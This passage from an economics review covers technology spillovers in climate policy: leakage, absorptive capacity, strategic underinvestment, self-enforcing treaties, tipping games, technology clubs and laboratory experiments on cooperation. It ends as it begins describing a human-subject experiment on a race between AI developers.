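Their result shows that the spread of technology can reverse leakage, but not how often it spreads far enough to do so, although leakage turns negative at moderate spillovers in a simulation in *Spill or leak?* (2014). Countries may still do too little even when leakage is reversed. According to Heal and Tarui, Golombek and Hoel also found that research is too low and emissions too high when research lowers marginal cost.

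### When the leader does less research

A country can use foreign research only if it has the engineers, licences and regulations to apply it, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. China and India, for example, built up wind power quickly with the help of licences from European manufacturers and engineers who moved between countries. In *Climate Change Mitigation with Technology Spillovers* (Foucart and Garsous, 2017), a poor country first chooses how much absorptive capacity to pay for, which sets λ. A rich country, the only one that does research, then decides how much to do, and finally both countries choose how much to cut emissions.

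For a given amount of research, a higher λ makes the poor country cut more. The rich country responds by cutting less, which is leakage again, but total cuts still rise. The rich country could do either more or less research. Each unit of research now brings more cuts from the poor country, but further cuts are worth less because the poor country's extra cuts have already removed part of the danger. Foucart and Garsous show that the rich country does less research when the value of further cuts falls steeply enough. They expect this near a known threshold, where a certain total of cuts would avert a catastrophe and further cuts would add little.

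They illustrate the two outcomes with two damage functions, both based on how far total cuts fall short of 2. Damage is half the square of the shortfall in the mild case and the full square in the severe case. A cut costs its square divided by twice the knowledge the country can use, and each unit of research costs 1. The table gives the results for λ = 0 and λ = 1, excluding the cost of the poor country's absorptive capacity.

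| | Mild, λ = 0 | Mild, λ = 1 | Severe, λ = 0 | Severe, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by the rich country | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Cut by the rich country | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| Cut by the poor country | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Total cost to the rich country | 1.83 | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.36 |
| Total cost to the poor country | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

In the mild case, the rich country does more research as λ rises, and both countries gain. In the severe case, it does about 30% less research and leaves half of the cuts to the poor country. Total cuts still rise, from 1.29 to 1.43, but the poor country is worse off than if it had never learned to use the technology. If the rich country had kept its research at 0.91, the poor country's cost would have been 0.52, so most of its loss comes from the fall in research.

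A poor country that expects this has good reason to refuse free technology. But in the severe case the two countries' combined cost falls by about a quarter, so the rich country could pay the poor one to accept and still be better off. Foucart and Garsous calculate that, if the two bargain as equals, the payment would be more than the absorptive capacity itself costs. They offer this as a reason for climate finance that does not depend on who caused the problem. Rich countries promised in 2010 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, and the annual sum had reached $61.8 billion in 2014.

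The model exaggerates the shift in some respects. The poor country has no technology of its own, so at λ = 0 it cannot cut at all, and any new capacity takes it from nothing to a large share of the work. The severe case also doubles both the value of every cut and the speed at which that value falls. The numbers therefore show that the bad outcome is possible, but give little indication of how steep the decline must be in practice. Foucart and Garsous admit that this would be difficult to estimate.

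### Staying expensive on purpose

A country may also avoid cheaper technology for strategic reasons, even when the technology costs nothing to develop. Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer (2015), in *Technological Transfers in Global Climate Policy*, credit this paradox to a 1994 paper by Buchholz and Konrad. If a country is known to be bad at cutting emissions, the others expect little from it and do more themselves. If it adopted a cheaper method, they would expect more from it and do less.

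Buchholz and colleagues give an example with ten identical countries that divide their income between consumption and cuts, each spending about 9% of its income on cuts. If one country finds a free way to get 1% more cuts for its money, it raises its spending on them by about 9% because they are now cheaper, and each of the others lowers its spending by about 1%. The innovator ends up worse off by about 0.7% of its income, while each of the others gains about 0.2%. The innovator would prefer not to have made the discovery, and would even prefer a method slightly more expensive than its original one.

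Spillovers remove the paradox because they lead the other countries to cut more too. If λ is 1, the innovator gains from the improvement once at least five of the other nine countries can use it. If all nine can use it, λ need only be above 4/9. In this model the innovator does best by giving its invention away, so Buchholz and colleagues suggest free patents.

However, other countries may not want the invention, even for free. When exactly five countries adopt it in full, they and the innovator each gain about 0.2% of their income, while the four that keep the old method each gain about 1.1%. Those four benefit from the extra cuts without being drawn into paying for more themselves. A country that could adopt the invention therefore has an incentive to claim that it cannot. This incentive disappears if the innovator's firms dominate the equipment market and set its standards, because adoption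 is then automatic.

The importance of the paradox depends on how strongly other countries react. In this example, each country can cut any amount at a constant marginal cost, so countries can easily take over cuts from one another. With only two countries, the other's reaction cancels the innovator's whole gain from a small improvement. In the earlier worked example at s = 0, where marginal cost rises with effort, the neighbour's reaction cancels only a quarter of the home country's gain from a small fall in its own costs. Kulakovskaya and Winkler (2020), in *Incentives for Technology Investments in International Climate Policy*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model without spillovers. In their model, the reaction always weakens a country's incentive to improve its methods of cutting emissions, but it outweighs the direct gain only when those methods are already good.

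Kulakovskaya and Winkler also find that the reaction strengthens a country's incentive to invest in adaptation, such as sea walls, because a country with good sea walls emits more, which leads the others to emit less. Strategic motives therefore push countries away from the research that would help others most.

Carbon capture also fits this pattern. A technology with high running costs commits a country to cutting emissions less in future. If other countries can see its research before they choose their own cuts, the country has another reason to do too much research on such technologies. Heal and Tarui report that their result on excessive research still holds when countries choose research first and cuts later.

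### Where the assumptions differ

These models give different results mostly because they are based on different assumptions about who does the research, when others see it and who can use it.

| | Who does the research | Do others see it before choosing their cuts? | Effect on the marginal cost of a cut | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heal and Tarui | Every country | No, in the main version | Lowers it, raises it or has no effect | All, automatically, to the same degree |
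| Foucart and Garsous | The rich country | Yes | Lowers it | The poor country, if it pays for the capacity |
| Buchholz and colleagues | A leading country or group | Yes | Lowers it | Some countries but not others |
| Kulakovskaya and Winkler | Each country for itself | Yes | Lowers it for methods of cutting emissions | Nobody |

Timing matters most for the strategic arguments, because rivals can react only to research they know about. A country that works in secret therefore cannot use its technology to push work onto others. Secrecy also keeps λ low, and Heal and Tarui find that countries can do too much research when λ is low. The case for giving inventions away depends instead on others seeing the invention, being able to use it and wanting to use it.

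Heal and Tarui assume identical countries for convenience, and they note that the results can change if countries differ. The countries that gain most may then do more research than is jointly optimal, even if research lowers marginal cost.

All four models treat a country as a single investor, although firms do much of the research. Foucart and Garsous point out that research that spreads abroad may benefit a rich country as a whole without rewarding the firms that do it, so governments would have to pay for some of it. Heal and Tarui argue that clean technology will spread anyway because firms want to sell it, and mention General Electric's worldwide marketing of carbon capture. But a sale lowers a foreign buyer's costs only if the firm charges less than the technology saves the buyer.

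## Theory: treaties and thresholds when costs fall with participation

Countries that do too little could sign a treaty to do more, and cost spillovers might make such a treaty easier to reach. But no authority above governments can force a country to join or stay, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members stay because it is in their own interest. Economists usually apply a test that d'Aspremont and colleagues devised in 1983 for price-fixing firms. Under this test, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stay, and no outsider would gain by joining.

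### Why most treaties stay small

Suppose the tsunamis in the buoy example threaten ten countries instead of two. Each buoy still saves every country $6 million, and a country outside the treaty still places three buoys. Treaty members count one another's savings, so each places six buoys if there are two members, nine if there are three, and so on.

| Treaty members | Buoys per member | Buoys in total | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that left |
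|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 180 | 171 |
| 3 | 9 | 48 | 207 | 207 |
| 4 | 12 | 66 | 252 | 279 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 900 | 1,467 |

This treaty can keep at most three members. With ten members, a country that left would save $891 million on its own buoys and lose protection worth only $324 million. *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2013) gives three as the standard result for models of this type, whatever the number of countries.

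A cost spillover can enlarge a treaty only if the saving depends on how many countries take part, or on whether a country is a member. If every buoy cost half as much for everyone, all the figures in the last four columns would double, but the limit on membership would still be three.

### Costs that fall as others act

Now suppose each of the ten countries chooses whether to act, for instance by moving its shipping to a clean fuel. Each country that acts brings a benefit of 5 to itself and to each of the other nine. Acting costs a country 10 minus the number of other countries that act, because suppliers and ports become cheaper as more countries use them.

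| Other countries acting | Cost of acting | Net gain from acting | Net gain if the cost stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 7 | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | −5 |

If the cost stayed at 10, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma in which none would act, although each would gain 40 if all did. With the falling cost, there is tipping, because a country loses by acting if fewer than five others act, breaks even if five do, and gains if more do. There are two equilibria, one where no country acts and one where all do, and the second is worth 49 to each country. Because acting is all or nothing, free-riding causes no shortfall in the second equilibrium.

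However, the cost has to fall far enough. If each additional country took only half a unit off the cost, acting would still cost 5.5 with nine others participating, and the prisoner's dilemma would remain. Efforts would be strategic complements, but the complementarity would be too weak to create a second equilibrium, which is the point of Cooper and John's condition on the slope.

*Getting to Zero*, a set of slides by the economist Scott Barrett (2022), builds a climate policy on the idea that costs fall with participation. Countries choose between an established polluting technology and a clean one that gets cheaper with every country that switches. If it gets cheaper fast enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a tipping game. Barrett proposes treaties to switch single sectors worldwide. In shipping, for example, ammonia could replace oil, but engines, ships and ports would all have to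 change.

Switching is risky because a country that switches when few others do pays nearly the full cost. In the ten-country example, a country that thought it equally likely that any number of the others, from zero to nine, would switch would expect to lose 0.5 by switching, so it would not switch. If research lowered the starting cost from 10 to 8, switching would break even with three others, and the same country would expect to gain 1.5. Research can also create a tipping point where there was none. When each country that switches lowers the cost by only half a unit, research that lowered it by one more unit would make switching worthwhile if all the others switched. Barrett notes that such research may be worth its cost to all countries together but not to any one of them, so they may need to cooperate to pay for it.

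Narita and Wagner add, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, that the effect that makes cooperation self-enforcing also leaves each country less certain what the others will adopt, which makes coordination harder. Theory alone cannot determine which equilibrium people will reach, so laboratory experiments on tipping games are useful.

### Minimum participation and early groups

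In the ten-country example, a single leader pays 10 and achieves nothing, because the next country still faces a cost of 9. If six countries act together, they break even on their own benefits, and the other four then gain by following. An early group therefore needs to be large enough that the rest will follow, but it does not have to take a loss.

A treaty can assemble such a group, but it can also stall with too few members. Two members that act together each gain 1. A third country would get 7 by joining and 10 by staying out, so a treaty of two passes both parts of the stability test and stops growing. A minimum-participation rule, under which the treaty takes effect only when enough countries have signed, prevents this. If the minimum is six, a country loses nothing by signing when too few others sign. When six sign, all ten countries end up acting.

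The rule depends on the signatories being willing to give up if they fall short. Five signatories would each gain 19 by going ahead without a sixth, so a country that expects them to do so has less reason to sign.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows two other weaknesses. To take effect, it needed at least 55 countries to join, including industrialised ones with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, objects that this minimum was so low that the treaty could take effect while limiting less than a third of global emissions. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto*, describe how the minimum also made one country indispensable. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty could not reach the 55% share without Russia, which used its position to win considerable concessions.

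### Research treaties

A 2006 paper by Barrett examines a pair of treaties, one to pay for research into a breakthrough clean technology and one to adopt it. It concludes that these treaties generally do no better than treaties on emissions, except when the technology has increasing returns, as in the tipping game.

Once a technology exists, a treaty to adopt it will be large only when countries have little to gain from full adoption. Suppose there are 20 countries, and each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1. If adoption costs 2.5, three countries will adopt together and gain 0.5 each. A fourth would rather stay out and gain 3, although each country would gain 17.5 if all 20 adopted. If adoption costs 18.5, the treaty needs 19 members, who again gain only 0.5 each, and full adoption would bring each country only 1.5.

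Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, reach a more hopeful result by letting research lower the cost of adoption. In their example with 20 countries, adoption costs 225 divided by total research. With 225 units of research, adoption costs 1, and each country is willing to adopt on its own. No treaty is needed, because each country knows that adoption will not happen if it withholds its share of the research.

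| | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, 225 units of research | – | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Treaty of 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Treaty of 16 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |
| All 20 cooperate | 13.29 | – | 13.29 |

The members of a 16-country treaty do only 60 units of research and accept a higher adoption cost of 3.75, which is cheaper overall. The treaty is stable because 15 members would each get less than the 7.75 they could get without a treaty. If one of the 16 left, the others would therefore dissolve the treaty, and the country that left would get 7.75 instead of 8.5.

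The result depends on which equilibrium countries expect without a treaty. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody does any research. If countries expected that one, the largest stable treaty would have ten members, who would gain almost nothing.

### Leakage to outsiders

Hoel and de Zeeuw assume that research helps every country equally. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, treaty members choose their research together and share all of it, while outsiders can use only a fraction λ of it. Each country still chooses its own emissions. A stable treaty has at most six members, however many countries there are. With ten countries, the stable treaty has six members if λ is at most 0.05, five up to 0.24, four up to 0.48 and three above that.

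The table gives world emissions for two values of λ in El-Sayed and Rubio's ten-country example. Without any research, emissions would be about 1,000.

| Treaty members | Emissions, λ = 0.025 | Emissions, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999.6 | 997.8 |
| 4 | 994.2 | 988.9 |
| 6 | 973.0 | 963.7 |
| All 10 | 798.7 | 798.7 |

If membership is fixed at fewer than all ten countries, leakage helps the world, because outsiders pollute less when they can use the members' research. But it also weakens the treaty. Members do more research when it prevents more emissions abroad, so a country saves more by leaving. With λ at 0.25, only four countries stay and emissions are 988.9. With λ at 0.025, six stay and emissions are 973.0. Less leakage is better for the world in this example, although both treaties achieve only a small part of what ten members could.

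El-Sayed and Rubio also consider a treaty that obliges members to share their research but not to do more of it. All countries join, regardless of their number or the value of λ, because leaving would save them little. The treaty achieves little for the same reason. It captures less than 19% of the possible gain with ten countries and less than 2% with 100.

*Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio 2015) assumes that once a country can use a certain amount of knowledge, its energy causes no emissions and further research has no value. New members therefore share a fixed total cost, so with ten members each pays a tenth. A country that leaves has to produce most of the missing knowledge itself or keep polluting.

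Rubio's example has ten countries and a λ of 0.05. At a moderate level of damage, a country that leaves the full treaty cuts its research from 0.1 to 0.077 units, but world emissions rise from zero to 8.65 and its net benefit falls from 49.90 to 49.01, so it stays. When damage is more than twice as high, a country that left would have to raise its research to 0.179 units. Compared with no treaty, full participation raises each country's net benefit by 23% in the first case and 59% in the second. When damage is very low, only six countries stay, but full participation would have added just 0.2%. In this example, all countries join when the treaty brings the largest gains, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

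Rubio's abstract limits the result to cases where spillovers are "not very important", but in the analysis a higher λ lowers the level of damage at which full participation becomes stable, as long as λ is below 1. With a higher λ, an outsider's research also cleans up other countries' energy, so the outsider wants to do more of it and saves less by leaving. The argument for stability fails only when λ reaches 1 and outsiders can use everything that members can.

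The two models therefore differ on leakage mainly because only one has a ceiling. If there is no ceiling, each new member adds to the research that every member must do, so leaving saves more as membership grows. A ceiling means that each new member lowers the others' costs instead. Rubio's result is a poor guide to technologies that make emission cuts cheaper without eliminating emissions.

### Technology clubs

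A treaty can also make membership attractive by keeping the technology from outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, link an unstable environmental treaty to a stable agreement on research. In the 1997 version, members share their research and outsiders get none of it, which makes the technology a club good. Carraro and Siniscalco give a numerical example in which every country joins, but Rubio points out that they do not calculate how much the countries gain.

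In the ten-country buoy example, a member gains $27 million by leaving a treaty of four and $567 million by leaving a treaty of ten. Access to the technology would have to be worth at least that much to each member to keep it in the treaty. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, confirm that countries have less reason to free-ride if they would lose access to foreign technology they want. But Buchner and colleagues used a model of the world economy to test whether this could bring the United States back into Kyoto, and found little support for the idea.

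*Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, by Eichner and Kollenbach, also distinguishes between spillovers to members and to outsiders. In its model, treaties that cover emissions, research and renewable energy grow when more technology spills over between members and shrink when more spills over to outsiders. With figures for the 30 largest emitters, such a treaty still includes only three to five countries. A treaty that covers emissions and research but lets members decide how much renewable capacity to build can include all 30. Members build less towards the end of such a treaty because they do not know whether another will follow. If one country leaves, the rest may sign only a short treaty, build less and emit more, which discourages countries from leaving.

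Greaker and Hjort (2023), in *International cooperation on the environment*, propose a club whose members each pay for research that may fail. Members can use any resulting patents for free and share the income from licences sold to outsiders. If each of ten countries has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The club sets a minimum number of members, so that countries unwilling to pay for research alone will pay if enough others do.

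The club charges the highest licence fee that outsiders will accept. In Greaker and Hjort's example this is 7.5, the full value of the technology to an outsider that uses it. The licence still makes the outsider's next cut in emissions cheaper, so the outsider cuts more. The club can charge this fee only if it is the sole inventor, because a rival with the same technology would drive the price to zero.

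The club does better by selling licences than by excluding outsiders. Each outsider that adopts the technology makes one further unit of cuts, worth 6 to every other country. If a club of five refused an outsider a licence, each member would lose 7.5, of which 6 is from lost cuts and 1.5 from lost fees. Outsiders can expect the club to relent, so a threat to exclude them for good is hard to believe.

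Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, raises a similar doubt about trade restrictions, warning that strong ones "may lack credibility and legitimacy". However, Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol partly to credible sanctions. Its members refused to trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, while a fund financed by industrialised countries helped to spread the substitutes to developing ones. Withholding a clean technology is a weaker threat than refusing to trade a harmful chemical, because it increases the danger to the countries that withhold it.

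## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, volunteers play a game for money while the experimenter changes one rule at a time. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, which nobody knows exactly for climate change, they can check whether people reach the equilibrium that theory predicts. Most of the experiments below test something that a cost spillover can produce, such as complementary efforts or tipping, without including the spillover itself. One experiment, in which a coalition invests in a clean project, comes close to the full problem.

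### Complements and substitutes over thirty rounds

Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, tested whether people cooperate more when their efforts are complements than when they are substitutes. They put 110 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands into pairs that stayed together for 30 paid rounds. In each round, both students chose a number from 0 to 28 and then saw each other's choice and earnings. The students knew in advance when the game would end and earned €9.30 on average for less than an hour.

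The number stands for effort. Half the pairs played a game of complements, with a best-response slope of +0.3, and half a game of substitutes, with a slope of −0.3. Everything else matched. In both games, the equilibrium was 14 each, worth 27.7 points per player, and the joint optimum was 25.5 each, worth 41.9 points. A student whose partner chose 25.5 could earn 60.1 points by exploiting this, again in both games. (Potters and Suetens also ran mirror-image versions in which low numbers helped the partner. The results did not differ significantly, so they pooled them.)

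The table measures cooperation on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the joint optimum.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 30 rounds | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| First round | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Last round | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Pairs that settled at the joint optimum | 11 of 28 | 11 of 27 |
| Average number of rounds they took to get there | 7 | 14 |
| Average of the other pairs | 0.20 | −0.08 |

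Cooperation was more than twice as high under complements. The difference was statistically significant overall but not in the first round. In each game, about 40% of pairs reached the joint optimum and stayed there until the last few rounds. The difference came partly from how long those pairs took to reach the optimum, but mainly from the pairs that never reached it.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If one student chooses 25.5 in the hope of cooperating, the reply that earns the other student the most is 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes. The pair then scores 0.65 in the first game and 0.35 in the second. Not all students chose the reply that earned the most. Even under substitutes, students tended to raise their own number a little after seeing their partner's rise, but this tendency was about twice as strong under complements.

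The matched payoffs make the comparison fair, but Potters and Suetens also held the equilibrium and the joint optimum fixed, and a cost spillover would shift both. They therefore measured the effect of the slope alone. Their design also required a slope below one-third, far below the slope of one needed for several equilibria to exist, so the result applies to mild complementarity and not to tipping.

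### Games without a known end

The advantage of strategic complements disappeared when the length of the game became uncertain. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the same payoffs with 160 Tilburg students. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing, so it lasted ten rounds on average. Each student played at least 20 games, with a randomly chosen partner for each.

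The average choice was 18.7 under complements and 19.1 under substitutes, or 0.41 and 0.44 on the scale above. The difference was not significant, but the averages combine two effects that partly offset each other. Almost 30% of choices under substitutes were at the joint optimum, compared with about 15% under complements. This contrast was sharpest in the first round of a game, when the students knew nothing about their new partner. By the end of the experiment, about 25% of them chose the joint optimum in that round under substitutes and only about 5% under complements. Among choices away from the optimum, the average was higher under complements, at 17.6 compared with 16.7 under substitutes, though this difference was not significant.

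A later version of the study, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), also reports significantly more cooperation in first rounds under substitutes. The difference does not last through the game because players under complements are more likely to follow a partner's cooperative move.

Mermer and colleagues attribute the difference in first rounds to risk. Under complements, trying to cooperate is riskier and failing to cooperate does less harm. A student who opens at 25.5 and has a partner who exploits this earns 5.9 points under complements and 10.7 under substitutes. The lone cooperator loses more under complements because high numbers earn more there mainly when both players choose them. Two players who both try to exploit each other earn 34.9 points each under complements but only 18.2 under substitutes.

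They quantify this by assuming that players either start cooperatively and then copy the partner or exploit the partner in every round. Under complements, starting cooperatively is the better strategy only if the partner has at least a 39% chance of doing the same. Under substitutes, a chance of about 4% is enough.

The results of the two experiments are compatible if complements make it riskier to start cooperating but easier to build cooperation up. In the first experiment, pairs played 30 rounds together and typically raised their numbers step by step, so the risk in any one round was small. In the second, a game could end at any moment, and cooperation depended more on someone choosing a high number at once. These students also met a new partner at least 20 times, so they had many chances to learn whether starting with a high number was worth the risk.

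Mermer and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. The two experiments alone cannot confirm it because they differ in the length of the game, the certainty of its end and the number of partners. A 2014 experiment by Embrey, Mengel and Peeters, which Mermer and colleagues discuss, provides some support. Players chose the joint optimum more often under complements than under substitutes when they could cheaply change strategy during the game, and less often when they could not.

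If the explanation is right, lower costs for followers should help most where countries can raise their effort in small steps and watch each other. Lower costs should help less where a country has to commit to a large project before it knows what its neighbour will do, as the first country to adopt a technology that gets cheaper with use does.

### Choosing between a dilemma and a tipping game

Countries negotiating a treaty can sometimes choose whether to limit emissions, which creates a prisoner's dilemma, or require a shared technology, which creates a tipping game. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) gave groups of five students a choice between these two games, using 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

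Each student held a red card and a black card and handed in one of them. Handing in the red card contributed to the public good. The table shows a student's payoff in tokens, worth €0.10 each, depending on how many of the other four handed in red.

| Others who hand in red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: red | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma: black | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
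| Good tipping game: red | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Costly tipping game: red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game: black | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the dilemma, choosing black always earns a player 3 tokens more than choosing red, although each player would get 10 if all chose red. In the good tipping game, red earns more once two others choose it, and each player again gets 10 if all choose red. In the costly tipping game, red earns more only once three others choose it, and players can get at most 8. This game represents a technology standard that countries can enforce but that costs more than the cheapest way of cutting emissions.

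Each group went through four phases. In each phase, the group chose a game by majority vote, with every vote visible, and then played it for five rounds. Of the 20 groups offered the dilemma or the good tipping game, 11 chose tipping immediately and the other nine switched to it at the next vote. All 20 groups offered the dilemma or the costly tipping game began with the dilemma, and ten never left it. In the last phase, nine of these groups played the tipping game and 11 played the dilemma.

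| Last phase, dilemma or costly tipping game | Groups that played the dilemma | Groups that played tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards handed in | 10% | 94% |
| Average payoff per round | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The groups that did better in the dilemma were the slowest to leave it, even though they would probably have earned more by switching to the tipping game. Of the students whose groups never tried the tipping game, 82% said afterwards that they would recommend the dilemma to new players. One wished new players "a more cooperative group than the one I had", apparently blaming the other players rather than the payoffs.

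Since groups chose their own game, those that switched may have contained better cooperators. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge they cannot rule this out. Their best evidence against it is a comparison among students who voted for the dilemma. In the last phase, those who were outvoted and played the tipping game earned 7.3 tokens per round, while those who got the dilemma earned 5.6.

In a further treatment, 20 groups had to play both the dilemma and the costly tipping game once before their first vote. Experience helped most of them, and 15 groups later chose tipping at least once. The other five had failed to coordinate on red in the compulsory tipping game and never chose tipping afterwards. No group failed to coordinate after voting for tipping. Seeing a majority vote for tipping probably reassured the students that enough others would hand in red, a signal they lacked in the compulsory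 game.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL. Tankers used to carry ballast water in their oil tanks and flush the mixture into the sea. Negotiators spent more than fifty years trying to limit the discharges directly. In the 1970s they turned to a standard that required tankers to keep oil and ballast water apart. It was more expensive, but ports could enforce it by turning away tankers that did not meet it.

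The tipping games make red attractive by taking away what a black card earns from other people's red cards, much as a technology club excludes outsiders. With a true cost spillover, red would instead become cheaper as others chose it, and free-riders would keep their benefits. If each red card in the dilemma lowered the cost of everyone else's red card by 2 tokens, the advantage of red over black would be the same as in the good tipping game, but a lone free-rider would earn 13 tokens instead of 5. Purely selfish players should behave identically in the two games, but real players might not, because some would resent paying for a free-rider who does so well.

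### A coalition that makes clean investment cheaper

The closest test of cost spillovers is *Luring others into climate action*, by Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni. They recruited 434 students at Bocconi University in Milan and put them into groups of seven. Each student divided 50 tokens between a dirty project and a clean one. A token in the dirty project earned its owner 10 but cost each group member, including the owner, 1. A token in the clean project earned its owner 6. Moving one token from dirty to clean therefore cost the owner 3 and saved the other six students 1 each.

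If the group put more than 105 of its 350 tokens into the dirty project, it crossed a catastrophe threshold and every member had a 50% chance of losing everything. A student's expected payoff was 75 if everyone invested only in the dirty project, and 255 if the group stopped exactly at the threshold with equal shares. Both outcomes were equilibria. The joint optimum was for everyone to invest only in the clean project, which gave each student 300.

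In most treatments, students first decided whether to join a coalition whose members had to limit their dirty investment. The limit fell with the size of the coalition, from 15 tokens each with all seven members to 5 each with two. Students outside the coalition saw its size and then chose freely. Unless all seven joined, the group could avoid the danger only if the outsiders also limited their dirty investment.

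The coalition could also raise the clean project's return by either 2% or 7% per member. In some treatments only members received the higher return, and in others everyone did. This is a cost spillover, because one student's decision to join reduces what others give up by investing cleanly. With three members and the 7% rate, for example, a student gives up 1.74 instead of 3 by moving a token to the clean project.

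Each student played eight rounds for money, with the groups reshuffled every time, and was paid for one of them. The average payment was €13.20, including €5 for turning up.

| Treatment | Average coalition size | Tokens in the dirty project (threshold 105) | Groups over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition possible | – | 191 | 89% |
| Coalition, no improvement | 1.7 | 166 | 83% |
| 2% improvement, members only | 2.5 | 154 | 81% |
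| 2% improvement, everyone | 1.8 | 137 | 68% |
| 7% improvement, members only | 4.3 | 117 | 56% |
| 7% improvement, everyone | 2.5 | 139 | 59% |

A coalition without a technology did little to reduce the danger. Its members set an example and dirty investment fell somewhat, but 83% of groups still crossed the threshold.

Sharing the improvement had two opposite effects, much as in El-Sayed and Rubio's treaty model. It shrank the coalition, since students could get the better return without joining, but it also made outsiders invest more cleanly. At the 2% rate, the coalition had few members to lose and the outsiders' response dominated, so the share of groups over the threshold fell from 81% to 68%. At the 7% rate, sharing cut the average coalition from 4.3 members to 2.5, and the two effects roughly cancelled, with 56% of groups over the threshold without sharing and 59% with it.

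Bosetti and colleagues conclude that sharing reduces total dirty investment even though it shrinks the coalition. Their averages support this at the 2% rate, but at the 7% rate dirty investment rose from 117 to 139 tokens with sharing. The data better support their practical advice, which is to let everyone use a technology of modest value, but to reserve at least some of the gains for members when the technology is good enough to attract a large coalition.

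The size of the outsiders' response is puzzling. With three members, the 2% rate lowers the sacrifice of a clean token only from 3 to 2.64. Yet in regressions that hold coalition size constant, an outsider put about six fewer tokens into the dirty project when the coalition shared this small gain. At the 7% rate, where the saving was much larger, sharing reduced dirty investment by fewer than three tokens. If only the saving mattered, the 7% rate should have had the larger effect. Outsiders may have responded partly to the gesture of sharing, or the difference may be partly chance. The regressions use 416 group observations, but these come from the same 364 students regrouped repeatedly, so they provide less evidence than 416 independent observations would.

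The spillover share λ was either 0 or 1, so the experiment cannot show the effects of partial sharing. The improvement depended on how many students joined, not on what they spent, and members could not choose their investment once they had joined. The experiment therefore measures how sharing affects membership and the behaviour of outsiders, but not whether a leader does less research when others can copy it.

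### Firms that share research

Experiments on competing firms let players choose how much research to do. *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*, by Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues, reviews several. In a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds, each player paid for draws from a container of numbered balls, and more draws meant a better chance of a marketable invention. Each player bought fewer draws when they could keep less of the gain or when more rivals took part.

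Suetens (2005) had pairs of players choose research spending for 27 rounds, with either no spillover or a full one. Research lowered a firm's production costs, and with a full spillover it lowered the rival's costs equally. The experiment compared three sets of rules:

- When the players could not communicate, they spent less on research with a full spillover than with none.
- When they could sign a binding contract to spend equal amounts, spending with a full spillover rose to the jointly best level.
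- When they could only announce their intentions, without any commitment, spending came close to the jointly best level with a full spillover but stayed near equilibrium with none.

The last result is surprising, because talk without commitment does not change the equilibrium. Suetens suggested that the announcements led players to see the game as a cooperative one. Strategic complementarity may also have helped. Potters and Suetens point out that competing firms' research efforts are strategic complements when spillovers are high and strategic substitutes when spillovers are low, and they expect more cooperation when the efforts are complements.

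Competition between firms discourages sharing. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, two firms raced for a patent and could share the cost of research until either broke the agreement. They made more joint discoveries when the prize was large, which represented weak competition in the market afterwards. In a 2014 experiment in Prague, Acconcia and colleagues found that firms cooperated without any subsidy when competition was weak or spillovers were not low. They conclude that subsidizing cooperation in those cases would waste public money.

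These experiments probably overstate how much spillovers discourage countries, because a country that leaks research on a shared danger gains from its neighbour's extra effort, whereas a firm that leaks research helps a competitor take its customers. The experiments are more relevant to countries whose companies compete to sell the technology, or that regard one another as rivals.

### A race between AI developers

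*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment solely about rivalry. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played one of two companies racing to develop a technology and chose safe or unsafe development in each round.

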